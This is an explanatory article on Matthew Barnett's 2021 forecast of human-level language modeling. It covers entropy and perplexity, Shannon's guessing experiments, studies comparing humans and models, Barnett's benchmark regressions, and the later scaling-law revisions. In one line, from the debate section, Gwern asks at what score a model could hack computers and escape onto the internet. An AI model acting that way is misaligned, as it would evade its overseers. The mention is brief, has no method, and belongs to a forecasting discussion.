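# Matthew Barnett's 2021 forecast of human-level language modeling

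## How is text prediction measured, and how good are people at it?

In 2021 the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett fitted straight lines to language models' record scores at predicting text. He then calculated when those lines would reach an estimate of the entropy of English, the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect predictor. He projected the mid-2020s, with wide uncertainty.

A language model is a system that assigns probabilities to sequences of text, usually by predicting each next piece from the pieces before it. The pieces may be characters, words or tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The measure used to score these predictions comes from information theory, the mathematical study of communication that dates from the 1940s, and it applies in the same form to a coin, a person or a neural network. Barnett's forecast compares a number that describes models with a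 number that describes the language. Researchers can measure the first to several decimal places, but the second is much harder to estimate, and most attempts have relied on people guessing text.

### Surprisal, entropy and perplexity

If a predictor gives an event the probability p and the event happens, its surprisal is −log₂ p bits. An event with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit, one with probability 1/4 carries 2 bits, and a certainty carries none. Entropy is the average surprisal for a predictor that has the true probabilities P:

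H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

Barnett explained this with a coin. Each flip of a fair coin carries 1 bit, whichever way it lands. If a coin comes up heads 90% of the time, heads carries 0.152 bits and tails 3.32, and the average is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.469 bits. A good compression program could therefore store a long record of the biased coin's flips in less than half the space it would use for a fair coin's. English is more like the biased coin, since a "u" nearly always follows a "q", and a reader can often finish a familiar phrase from its first few words.

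Nobody has the true probabilities of English. What researchers can measure is cross-entropy, the average surprisal of a predictor with probabilities Q at text that really follows P. It splits into two parts:

H(P, Q) = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

The second term, the KL divergence, comes from the predictor's errors and is zero for a perfect predictor. For the 90–10 coin, a predictor that gives each side 50% scores 1 bit per flip, of which 0.469 comes from the coin's randomness and 0.531 from the predictor's errors. An overconfident predictor that gives heads 99% scores 0.677. The split is easy to compute for a coin, but for English a researcher sees only the total. A cross-entropy of 1 bit per character could therefore mean that the model is perfect and English is fairly unpredictable, or that the model is mediocre and English is very predictable.

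Papers on language models usually report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the cross-entropy in bits. A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it faced 20 equally likely options. Perplexity depends on the unit being predicted, because guessing a word is harder than guessing a letter. To compare models that use different units, researchers can divide the total cross-entropy of a text by its number of characters, which gives bits per character.

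### From characters to words

The Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* text with a little over a million words, was for years a standard test. Graves (2013), in *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave the average word in its test portion as about 5.6 characters, so that

word perplexity ≈ 2^(5.6 × bits per character)

Claude Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) estimated the entropy of English at 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. At 5.6 characters per word, that is 3.36 to 7.28 bits per word. Word perplexity is 2 raised to the number of bits per word, so Shannon's range corresponds to perplexities of about 10 to 155. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, scored a perplexity of 20.5 on the Penn Treebank. That is equivalent to 4.36 bits per word, or about 0.78 bits per character, which is in the lower part of Shannon's range.

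Word length is in an exponent, so a small change in it can change the result a lot. Shannon's figures are for an alphabet of 27 symbols, the letters and the space, so the length of each word must include a space. If 5.6 counted only letters, the exponent would need 6.6 characters per word, and the lower figure would rise from about 10 to about 16. But the 5.6 appears to include the space already, which makes 10 the better figure. Graves used the same 5.6 to convert the scores of a network that predicted spaces as well as letters. Shannon put the average English word at 4.5 letters, or 5.5 characters with a space, so *Wall Street Journal* words would have to be unusually long to average 5.6 letters. *Advances in Optimizing Recurrent Networks* (2012) puts the test text at 442,000 characters, or about 5.4 for each of the 82,000 words that Graves counted.

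Other mismatches are harder to correct. Shannon's alphabet had no punctuation or digits, whereas Graves's character network used 49 symbols. The usual version of the Penn Treebank also replaces every word outside a list of 10,000 with a marker for "unknown word". A conversion between the two scales is therefore only a rough guide.

### Shannon's guessing game

Shannon began with frequency tables. For a 26-letter alphabet, letter frequencies alone give 4.14 bits per letter, pairs of letters bring this down to 3.56, and triples to about 3.3. There were no tables for longer sequences, where much of what makes English predictable (idiom, grammar, the subject under discussion) has its effect. So Shannon replaced the tables with a person, reasoning that anyone who speaks a language has an enormous implicit knowledge of its statistics.

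In Shannon's experiment, a person saw a passage up to some point and guessed the next letter until they got it right. Shannon recorded how many guesses each letter took. With 100 characters of context, the first guess was right for 80 letters out of 100 and the second for another 7. The guess counts carry the same information as the passage, because an identical twin of the guesser would make the same guesses in the same order and could use the counts to recover the text. Shannon could therefore estimate the text's entropy from the counts.

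Write qᵢ for the share of letters that took i guesses, and F for the entropy of the next letter given the letters in view. Shannon proved that for an ideal guesser

Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ F ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

Guess counts give only a lower and an upper bound on entropy, because texts with different entropies can produce the same counts. Suppose a guesser needs one guess for 75% of letters and two for the other 25%. Half the letters might be certain and the rest toss-ups between two candidates, which gives an entropy of 0.5 bits per letter. Or every letter might be a 75–25 choice between two candidates, which gives 0.81 bits. The formulas for the bounds return exactly these two values. The lower bound is the true entropy only if every letter is an even choice among some number of candidates, and Mahoney, a co-organiser of a prize for compressing Wikipedia, remarks that English is obviously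 not like this.

Shannon's published bounds for 100 letters of context were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, but they rest on very little data. Mahoney recomputed them from the raw counts and got 0.65 and 1.24, then crudely smoothed the counts and got 0.68 and 1.43. Mahoney's two upper bounds correspond to perplexities of about 124 and 258 on the Penn Treebank scale, so the perplexity can double depending on how one treats about twenty letters that the guesser missed on the first try.

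The lower figure, which matters most for Barnett's forecast, has two further problems. First, the proof assumes an ideal guesser, and Shannon's was human. Shannon acknowledged this but judged from rough calculations that the bound was loose enough to more than offset the error. Second, Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019) point out in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* that the formula bounds the uncertainty of a letter given a limited stretch of text, and this uncertainty can only fall as the stretch grows. A reader given whole chapters might predict better. So 0.6 is not a lower bound on the entropy of English, although people often quote it as one.

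Ren and colleagues also repeated Shannon's guessing game, with 683 people recruited through Amazon's crowd-work service, and collected 172,954 predictions on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The lowest upper bound they observed directly was 1.41 bits per character, with 69 characters in view. Extending a fitted curve to unlimited context gave 1.22. They concluded that a stable estimate may need about a thousand predictions at each context length, and that smaller samples can give estimates that are too low. Shannon used a hundred predictions at each length. Earlier repetitions with one or two guessers had given about 1.6, and results from one with eight people ranged from 1.62 to 3.00. Ren and colleagues' guessers were anonymous online workers of unknown fluency, and some may have looked up the answers, but their share of correct first guesses rose to nearly 80% with more context,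 close to what Shannon found.

### Wagers and ratings

The guessing game throws away information, because it records the order of the guesses and not the confidence behind them. In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King turned it into gambling. The player divides a stake among the 27 symbols before each letter appears, and the money on the correct symbol pays 27 to 1. A player who spreads the money according to the true probabilities makes it grow as fast as possible in the long run, and the growth rate reveals the player's cross-entropy:

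bits per character = log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ (final capital ÷ starting capital)

for n letters. Someone who bets evenly every time never gains anything and scores log₂ 27, or 4.75 bits. Twelve people played on 75 characters from *Jefferson the Virginian*, the biography that Shannon had used. Their individual scores, as Ren and colleagues report them, ran from 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character, and two more people scored 1.26 and 1.30 on a longer passage from another book. The figure that later work tends to quote, for instance Teahan and Cleary (1996), in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, is an upper bound of 1.25.

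This method is cleaner than Shannon's but demanding for the player. When Ren and colleagues tried it online, most participants gave up before the end. The method also penalises people who judge probabilities badly, even if they have a good idea of what comes next.

Shen, Oualil and colleagues (2017), in *Estimation of Gap Between Current Language Models and Human Performance*, estimated human-level perplexity without asking people to predict text. They had models generate sentences and asked people to rate how human each one looked, from 0 to 3. Each source of text was scored by dividing the number of its sentences rated 3 ("clearly human") by the number rated 0. This score correlated closely with perplexity across the available models, so the researchers fitted a cubic curve and extended it to the score of human writing. The curve gave a perplexity of 12, and they estimated that models would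 need another 10 to 20 years of research to reach that level.

In 2020, a presentation on GPT-3 by Steve Omohundro compared the model's perplexity of 20.5 with this 12, given as the perplexity of humans, and the comparison spread. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) made two objections in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*. The lesser one is that the numbers come from different texts, 12 from the One Billion Word benchmark and 20.5 from the Penn Treebank. The one they call fatal is that the best model used to fit the curve was a small recurrent network, and the human score lay far outside the range of the data, where a cubic can take almost any value. The "human" perplexity also depends partly on how careless the raters were, because the ratio used for scoring grows without limit as raters stop mistaking real sentences for fake ones. The 12 describes a hypothetical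 model whose sentences would pass the rating test, and no person ever scored it.

The figures below are converted to one scale, at 5.6 characters per word. They come from different texts, so only the large differences between them mean much.

| Figure | Bits per character | Word perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, Shannon | 0.60 | 10 |
| Model that would pass the rating test, Shen and colleagues | 0.64 | 12 |
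| GPT-3 on the Penn Treebank | 0.78 | 20.5 |
| 683 guessers, extrapolated, Ren and colleagues | 1.22 | 114 |
| Best single network in 2013, Graves | 1.23 | 117 |
| Wagers, Cover and King | 1.25 | 128 |
| Upper bound, Shannon | 1.30 | 155 |

The 2013 network's score was already within the range of the human guessers' scores. The network had about 54 million adjustable weights, which is tiny by later standards, and it was trained on less than a million words.

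### People against models on the same text

None of this work directly compared people and modern language models at predicting the same ordinary text. Shlegeris and colleagues, most of them then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, ran two such comparisons. Both used text from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, divided into tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000.

In the first experiment, players guessed the most likely next token in a random passage, saw the correct one, and then guessed the next. Sixty people from Redwood's staff and advisers and a Facebook group were paid $30 an hour and made 18,530 guesses. They were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data, and Ada, the smallest GPT-3 model with an estimated 350 million parameters, beat every player. (The team's first forum post on the work, *Language models seem to be much better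 than humans at next-token prediction*, reported 49% for GPT-3.) Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took around five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%. The human result agrees with an earlier neuroscience study by Ariel Goldstein and others, in which the combined guesses of 50 people at a podcast transcript were right 28% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

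A top guess reveals nothing about the rest of a predictor's probabilities, and perplexity depends on all of them. Nobody can write out 50,000 probabilities for every token, so the second experiment inferred them from comparisons. The player read an opening of up to 120 tokens and saw two candidates for the next one, the real token and one that GPT-2 small had generated. The player then chose one of eleven probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that a given candidate was the real one. An answer of 90% means that the player finds that candidate nine times as likely as the other. Probabilities over the whole vocabulary add up to 1, so the probability h(y) that a person gives the true token y follows from such ratios:

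h(y) = 1 ÷ Σ h(x)/h(y), summed over all tokens x

Most of that sum comes from a few likely tokens, and the team estimated it from a sample of these. They also weighted the scores so that players did best by reporting an honest ratio and gained nothing by trying to spot the machine's candidate. Nineteen people completed a set of 40 comparisons and eleven completed a set of 80, for a total of 1,640. To pool the comparisons, the researchers had to assume that everyone has the same probabilities, which they call dubious in their forum post. The team put the models through the same procedure, and the estimated human perplexity was higher than that of every model tested.

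This estimate could be wrong in either direction. Small samples make any predictor look better than it is, by up to half a bit in a check on models with known scores, and correcting for that would make the human score worse. Calibration problems make people look worse at prediction than they are. Some players found the scoring confusing, people are poor at putting numbers on their confidence, and the eleven options didn't let players indicate that one token was a thousand times more likely than another. When the researchers rounded all the answers more coarsely, the models' perplexity rose considerably and the humans' barely changed, which suggests that much of the models' advantage comes from assigning finer-grained probabilities.

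Tokenization is the other main caveat. A token can be a fragment of a word, so a player who knows which word is coming may still name the wrong fragment. More practice might fix this. When the researchers limited the second experiment to the 84 of 120 cases in which the right token was a whole word, the ranking did not change. The models may also have seen some of the test pages in training, but the researchers found that this probably made little difference.

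The authors weakened some of their claims in response to peer review. In the 2022 version, they wrote that people did worse than even a two-layer toy model, and that with enough practice some people might consistently beat GPT-1 but nothing substantially larger. In the 2024 revision, they dropped the two-layer claim. They no longer regard GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) as clearly better than people, and they allow that some people could, with practice, beat it or even GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters). They still think it very unlikely that the best humans could beat substantially larger models.

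Readers of the forum post objected that the contest was unfair. A Go program is called superhuman when it beats professionals who have trained for years, and five hours of a guessing game is not comparable training. The objection is reasonable, since people might predict text better with more practice. But people without that training, including motivated ones, still predict web text worse than fairly small models do.

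That finding is consistent with GPT-2 writing much worse prose than most adults, because a writer needs only one sensible way to continue a sentence, while a predictor has to spread its probability correctly over all of them. This includes choices that no reader cares about, such as whether to write "that's" or "that is". Predicting web text is also easier with a memory for names and facts that no person has.

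The team noticed that its results conflicted with Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, which is a perplexity of roughly 7 to 60 for tokens of 4.5 characters. Barnett replied in the comments that Shannon wanted the entropy of English for an ideal predictor and used human guessers only to estimate it. The researchers agreed, but answered that the numbers still describe people too, because human guessers stood in for the ideal one. They are right about the 1.3, which is a human guesser's score and so includes the guesser's errors as well as the entropy of the text, while Barnett's description fits the 0.6, an attempt to estimate the entropy alone. Models from 2019 and 2020 had reached or passed ordinary human guessers before Barnett wrote, and GPT-3 scored far below 1.3 bits on the Penn Treebank. The dates in his 2021 forecast depend instead on the 0.6. If that is the right value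 for the text, which is uncertain, a model can match it only by removing nearly all of its own error.

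## How did Barnett get from benchmark records to a date?

Barnett needed a trend in models' scores and a target score. He set the target at 0.6 bits per character, the bottom of Shannon's range. He called a model human-level when its KL divergence reaches zero, but acknowledged that such a model would technically be superhuman.

### From a leaderboard to a straight line

Barnett estimated the trend from Papers With Code, a website where users logged machine-learning papers' results on standard tests. Very few of its entries dated from before 2014. He kept benchmarks that had at least five record-setting papers and at least one result from 2020 or later. Eight qualified. This rule excluded benchmarks that had too few points to fit a line or that researchers had abandoned. It may also favour benchmarks with fast progress, because researchers tend to drop a benchmark once its scores stop improving.

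Some of the eight report bits per character and others report perplexity per word. Bits per word are the base-2 logarithm of perplexity, so halving perplexity always removes one bit per word, whether it falls from 80 to 40 or from 20 to 10. At 5.6 characters per word, that is about 0.18 bits per character. If the trend in bits is a straight line, perplexity therefore falls by the same percentage every year.

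For each benchmark Barnett fitted a line, score = a + b × date, in which b is negative because scores fall as models improve. He then solved for the date at which the line reaches 0.6:

date = (0.6 − a) ÷ b

Barnett extrapolated from the records in two ways. Method 1 uses one point for each new record, placed at its publication date. Method 2 uses one point every 14 days, giving the record at the time. The results can differ a lot when a record has stood for years. Suppose a benchmark's record was 1.3 bits in year 0, 1.2 in year 1 and 1.1 in year 2, and nobody has beaten it by year 4. Method 1 fits a line to three points, which falls by 0.1 bits a year and reaches 0.6 in year 7. Method 2, with one point a year for simplicity, adds two more points at 1.1, which halve the slope and delay the date to year 13.

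Method 2 thus treats a period without new records as evidence, while method 1 ignores the time since the last record. But the extra points in method 2 repeat old measurements, so they make the fit look better supported than it is.

### Eight dates from three kinds of text

These are the dates on which Barnett's lines reach 0.6 bits per character:

| Benchmark | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
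| Penn Treebank (words) | 6 July 2024 | 14 September 2024 |
| Penn Treebank (characters) | 12 November 2034 | 17 April 2035 |
| WikiText-103 | 11 November 2021 | 27 September 2022 |
| enwiki8 | 15 June 2022 | 6 February 2023 |
| One Billion Word | 6 January 2029 | 22 April 2027 |
| Text8 | 17 March 2022 | 21 March 2025 |
| Hutter Prize | 22 June 2022 | 17 March 2025 |
| WikiText-2 | 10 June 2022 | 11 October 2024 |

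For method 1, Barnett reported a median of June 2022 and a mean of December 2024, and he based his "mid 2020s" forecast on the mean. The eight dates range from November 2021, the year he was writing, to April 2035. Seven of them are later under method 2, which would be expected if many records had stood for a while by 2021.

The average depends heavily on one benchmark, the character-level Penn Treebank. Leaving it out moves the mean about a year and a half earlier under either method. Barnett gave no averages for method 2, but they follow from his table:

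| Average | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all eight | June 2022 | December 2024 |
| Mean of all eight | December 2024 | January 2026 |
| Mean without character-level Penn Treebank | July 2023 | September 2024 |
| Mean with equal weight for each source of text | December 2026 | March 2027 |

The last row is there because the eight benchmarks are far from independent. Five of them use Wikipedia. Enwiki8 and the Hutter Prize benchmark are the same file, the first 100 million bytes of a copy of Wikipedia, and Text8 is Wikipedia text reduced to lower-case letters and spaces. WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 share a test set and differ mainly in the amount of training text. Both Penn Treebank benchmarks use the same *Wall Street Journal* articles, and One Billion Word uses other news. Under method 1, the Wikipedia benchmarks have the five earliest dates, all within eight months of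 each other, so the median of June 2022 is in effect a forecast for Wikipedia. The benchmarks also share record-setting models, since GPT-2 set records on several of them at once.

The duplicates show how noisy the method is. Enwiki8 and the Hutter Prize have the same text and units, yet their dates under method 2 are two years apart, a gap that can only come from which papers users logged under each name. The two Penn Treebank dates are ten years apart. A likely reason is that GPT-3, which had learned from far more text than the benchmark supplies, held the word-level record, while the character-level records came from models trained on the benchmark alone.

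Barnett also tried thresholds of 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 bits instead of 0.6 and found that the dates changed by a few years at most. If a benchmark's trend line falls by 0.05 bits a year, moving the threshold by 0.1 bits moves the date by two years. But he applied each threshold to every benchmark, even though their texts differ. Shannon's figure is for letters and spaces, which describes Text8 well. Enwiki8 also contains punctuation, digits and web page markup, so its entropy could be quite different.

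### What Barnett claimed

Barnett published the forecast in the journal of the forecasting site Metaculus, and then on the forum LessWrong with a preface that played it down. He wrote that the model was not his "inside view", meaning his own judgement from reasoning about the specifics. He said that he had only run a regression, that his code, graphs and equations probably contained errors, and that he saw credible reasons to doubt the results. He still thought the results were worth taking literally for a while, because anyone can predict that a trend will slow down for some unknown reason, and proposing a better model is harder.

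Barnett also listed weaknesses in his method. He had not estimated the entropy of each dataset, and the records depended on user submissions, which were unreliable and incomplete. He had used straight lines "blindly", and another kind of curve might fit better. Many recent records came from models with extra training data, which one could reasonably call cheating. Even so, he would have been surprised if a more robust analysis had given a date more than 20 years from his own mean.

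Barnett concluded that either the trends would break down soon or human-level language models would probably arrive within a decade or two. This is a much weaker claim than the headline date of the mid-2020s, since arrival in 2040 would satisfy it. He offered several Metaculus questions to test the forecast.

Barnett expected that human-level language models would matter far more to the economy than programs that play chess or Go. He said that most human labour, apart from physical work, can arguably be turned into a language modeling problem, and OpenAI already seemed to be betting that programming would be next.

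He had several reservations about how soon this would happen:

- Human-level models might exist by the end of 2024 and still be too expensive to use widely, since part of the recent progress came from higher spending on training.
- A model that predicts human text will imitate human mistakes. Given the opening words of a proof that P = NP, a famous unsolved problem in computer science, the likeliest continuation is the work of a crank or a hoaxer, even if a real proof exists. Barnett therefore thought that users might need expert skill in writing prompts.
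- Businesses take time to deploy new technology, and regulation could delay it further.

He also pointed to a 2020 draft report in which Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy forecast when AI would transform the economy. Her dates were considerably later than his.

### Does perplexity track ability?

A trend in perplexity scores is relevant to jobs only if better prediction brings more useful abilities, and Barnett gave two arguments that it does. First, he argued that perplexity is hard to game. Developers can often raise a model's score on a particular test without improving the model in general, but apart from easily detected cheating, a model can predict English extremely well only by modeling it extremely well. Second, he cited evidence from Meena, a Google chatbot. Google's researchers had people judge whether its replies made sense and were specific to the conversation, and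 the ratings correlated strongly with perplexity.

Most of the debate about this took place in late 2021, in the comments on a long exchange between the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano expected AI to transform the world fairly gradually, while Yudkowsky thought the decisive changes could be abrupt. Barnett posted his Penn Treebank graph in support of gradual progress. He wrote that GPT-3 was ahead of the trend, but only by a year or two, and suggested that it had attracted so much attention because OpenAI was good at "marketing", a word he later withdrew.

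The writer Gwern Branwen, whom Barnett's post credits with the term "scaling hypothesis", replied that OpenAI's marketing had consisted of putting a paper online without even a tweet. In Gwern's view, GPT-3 was important because it showed abilities that nobody had predicted and that perplexity does not measure. Gwern argued that Penn Treebank scores alone would not let a forecaster predict that a model at 0.95 bits per character is a toy, one at 0.90 is largely useless, and one at 0.80 is useful. A forecaster with only the graph could extend the line, but could not say at what score a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet, when it will learn a new task from a few examples, or how much money the next 0.01 bits is worth.

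Gwern also suggested that perplexity falls smoothly because it averages over hundreds or thousands of abilities, each of which might follow its own S-curve, flat at first, then steep, then flat again. The average can fall steadily even while each ability improves suddenly. Gwern allowed that perplexity can at least show that a model has reached human level, but compared this to learning from the click of a revolver that the chamber was empty.

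Barnett answered that researchers actively study how perplexity relates to performance on particular tasks, and that he would be surprised to find many sharp breaks in the relationship, though he accepted that arithmetic might be one. He argued that if such breaks were common, his critics should be able to name a measurable ability, predict a jump in it and bet on the prediction. He also found it suspicious that the quantities said to jump were always hard to measure. Tamay Besiroglu, who later co-wrote the forecast's 2023 successor with Barnett, asked why straight-line trends plotted against computing power should be acceptable if those plotted against time were meaningless.

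Yudkowsky sided with Gwern and called the appeal to smooth trends a kind of shell game, in which people point to one smooth measure and then promise that something else will be smooth too. Christiano called this "totally bogus". He was willing to forecast revenue, jobs or any existing benchmark, and said that anyone who thought these were the wrong measures should propose others. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), which attributes these comments by name, restates Gwern's point by describing a model that improves gradually in perplexity but suddenly in the abilities people care about.

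Another commenter, Edouard Harris, pointed out that some jumps are easy to measure because developers increase the size of their models in large steps. An ability with a continuous S-curve can therefore go from nearly absent to half complete between one model and the next, as arithmetic did with GPT-3. A commenter called Vaniver explained that a useful trend line needs a known threshold. Go programs have Elo ratings, a scale on which the gap between two players gives the odds of a win. One can predict the sudden change from losing to winning by extending the smooth trend in the programs' ratings to the level of human professionals. A perplexity graph could do the same for commercial use only if somebody knew in advance which score makes a model worth paying for.

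In 2021 nobody knew how to tell from a model's perplexity what it could do. This weakens Barnett's predictions about work more than the date itself. The 0.6 line marks the end of the scale, where even Gwern agreed that perplexity is informative, but a model could become economically important long before reaching it. A model could also come close to the line and still lack important abilities. In *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, a November 2021 post, the blogger nostalgebraist imagined that most of the abilities people associate with general intelligence lie in the last small bit of loss above the entropy of text. The difference could be too small to detect without far larger test sets, so a record-setting model would appear to have reached the floor while still lacking those abilities.

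### Predicting test scores from loss

In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, measured the relationship that the commenters were arguing about. They collected results for 36 model sizes from 11 architectures and estimated each model's loss with a scaling law, a fitted formula that gives loss from a model's size and the amount of its training data. They then fitted S-curves relating loss to test scores and tested them by predicting the results of the strongest models, which they had held back. For average scores on two large collections of tests, the typical error was 6 percentage points for predictions across a tenfold increase in computation. They could predict more than half of the individual tasks to within 10%, but a few predictions were far off.

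This supports Barnett on broad averages and Gwern on particular abilities. It also supports Gwern's complaint about timing, because the curves worked only once models had made some progress on a test, and results from weak models gave little warning of a steep rise.

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) gives stronger evidence for Barnett's side. The study compared models' bits per character with their benchmark scores and found nearly straight-line relationships. The correlations were −0.88 for a test of everyday common sense, −0.95 for trivia questions and −0.89 for MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Squaring these correlations shows that bits per character accounts for 78% to 90% of the variation in models' scores. However, the study compared existing models, so the same relationship is not guaranteed to hold for better ones.

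*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reached a more sceptical conclusion. It re-examined models from two earlier projects and found that better perplexity did not always bring better task scores. As few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. Among the others, some scores jumped, some fell before they rose and some had no trend. The choice of training text, or even of the text used to measure perplexity, could change the result.

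*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which cites that count, offers a way to reconcile the findings. Much of the irregularity comes from predicting task scores directly from data and computation. When researchers predict from loss instead, models with the same perplexity have the same abilities, even if nobody could have predicted what those abilities would be. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports the same pattern. Models of different sizes, trained with different strategies for stretching limited data, fell on a single curve relating loss to average accuracy on five tests. For harder tests, on which small models score no better than chance, the researchers measured the probability that models gave to the correct answer. That probability also followed one curve, but it is itself a measure of prediction, and a smooth trend in it does not show when a model will start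 answering correctly.

So perplexity appears to rank models well by capability but to predict poorly what a model with a record score will be able to do. Vaniver's horizontal line can only be located by observing models that reach it.

Further training can change even the ranking of models by loss. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared small models before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, here step-by-step reasoning problems. Lower loss before fine-tuning usually went with better results afterwards. But some models with similar losses scored differently, and in three of the five groups some models with lower loss did worse than models with higher loss. The models in those three groups had only half a billion to a billion parameters, so the effect may differ in large ones. Barnett's records measure only how well a model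 predicts text, not what fine-tuning adds.

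## Why did Barnett rebuild the method on scaling laws?

In a 2023 post, *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett wrote that his earlier approach had "hand-waved away some important details". His main concern was his 2021 definition of a human-level model as one whose score equals the entropy of English. By 2023 he thought that meeting this definition literally would require infinite computation.

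His reason was a scaling law from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters (the adjustable weights of a network), and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's loss, N its number of parameters and D the number of tokens in its training data. The other letters are constants, including E, the irreducible loss. The second term is the loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the loss from its limited data. These terms shrink as N and D grow, but neither reaches zero. If E is the entropy of the text, the second and third terms add up to the model's KL divergence, and only an infinitely large model with infinite data would meet the 2021 target.

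Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69 nats per token. A nat is 1.44 bits, so at 4.5 characters per token, the average in OpenWebText, this is about 0.54 bits per character, close to the 0.6 that Barnett took from Shannon. The comparison is rough because the texts and vocabularies differ. Still, 0.6 may have been a fair guess at the floor. Barnett's mistake was to expect a trend line to keep the same slope until it reached the floor.

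### Why a straight line could fit for years

The 2021 lines relate scores to dates, but a scaling law contains no dates. The two can agree if the computation used to train record-setting models multiplies by the same factor every year. Under the scaling law, the gap between those models' loss and E would then shrink by roughly the same percentage each year, so the loss would fall quickly at first and flatten as it approached E.

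Over a few years, such a curve is hard to tell from a straight line. For example, a benchmark score might start at 1.3 bits per character, with a floor of 0.6, and the gap between them might shrink by 10% a year. A straight line fitted to the first six annual scores would pass within about 0.01 bits of each, but it would reach 0.6 in year 12, when the actual score would still be 0.80.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, found roughly the steady growth that this explanation requires. They collected over 200 results on WikiText and the Penn Treebank from 2012 to 2023, and fitted a scaling law in which better algorithms make the same model size and data more effective each year. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, better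 algorithms from 2014 to 2023 were worth about a 22,000-fold increase in computation, while the computation developers used grew about a millionfold.

Ho and colleagues attributed 60–95% of the improvement in scores to larger models and datasets, and 5–40% to algorithms. The split is uncertain because developers usually adopted new algorithms and larger budgets at the same time. They also left E out of their main formula because, even with two more years of results than Barnett had, they could not estimate well from these benchmarks where the curve would flatten.

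Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, question whether algorithms improve steadily with time. They removed various improvements from small models and found that together these had reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of ten. They estimated that improvements they had not tested would add less than another factor of ten. Most of the gains they could account for came from two changes that help more at larger scale. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, to transformers, the design behind the GPT models. The other was the better balance between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. In the experiments, transformers needed 7.9 times less computation than LSTMs to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one.

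If Gundlach and colleagues are right, algorithms seemed to improve steadily largely because computing budgets grew steadily, by a factor of about 4.1 a year. Barnett's 2021 lines would then mostly reflect that growth, and they could flatten well above E if it slowed.

### The dispute over "human-level"

If no model can reach E, a forecast needs another target. Barnett had already proposed one in the forum comments on the study by Shlegeris and colleagues, which found people worse than small models at guessing the next token. He thought it was misleading for the researchers to call such models "wildly superhuman at language modeling". He argued that developers build language models to compete with people at writing, so a model is human-level when judges can no longer tell its long texts from human ones. He compared this to a robot that learns tennis by imitating human players. Most people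 would call the robot human-level once it plays as well as humans do, even if it could predict an expert's next muscle movement long before it could play that well.

The study's authors replied that "language modeling" is a reasonable name for the task developers train the models on. Some language models, such as Google's BERT, cannot really be used to write. They also noted that Barnett's standard resembled Shen and colleagues' rating test, which they had criticised.

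The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that models would also beat people on long texts, because the log probability of a whole text is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. Barnett answered that if a person and a model each wrote an article, the person's would be far more probable under the true distribution of human articles, because the model's would contain incoherent passages that no person would write. Shah replied that this was a point about generating text, whereas language modeling means modeling the whole distribution. He also objected that if the task is to produce what humans produce, humans are optimal by definition and no AI system can exceed them. Shah doubted that he could pass Barnett's test himself, since a judge who learned over time would notice the peculiarities of his style.

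Much of this disagreement arises because KL divergence is not symmetric. Shah was talking about KL(P‖Q), which is part of a model's loss. It averages over human text and penalises a model that gives low probability to what people write. Barnett was talking about KL(Q‖P), which averages over the model's own text and penalises a model that writes what people would not. A small model can beat people on the first measure and do badly on the second if it gives some probability to nearly everything people write but also to a lot of nonsense.

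Shah is right that indistinguishability cannot measure superhuman ability, but a forecast of when models could replace human writers does not need to measure it.

### From loss to the length of a text

Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu built a forecasting method on this standard and called it the Direct Approach. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) assumes that a model is competent if its work cannot be distinguished from that of human experts. If a model's research papers contained errors that human experts do not make, a good judge could use those errors to identify the model. A competent model can still be distinguishable, as when a Go program is easy to recognise because it plays far better than any human.

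The calculation begins with the reducible loss, the part of the scaling law above E, and treats it as the model's KL divergence. Hoffmann and colleagues' own model Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. With the constants as they published them,

406.4 ÷ (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 0.084 + 0.163 = 0.247 nats per token

An ideal judge would know the exact probabilities that people and the model give to every token. The judge starts at even odds and reads one token at a time. If people are twice as likely as the model to write a token, the odds that a person wrote the text double. On human text, the logarithm of the odds rises by an average of KL(P‖Q) per token.

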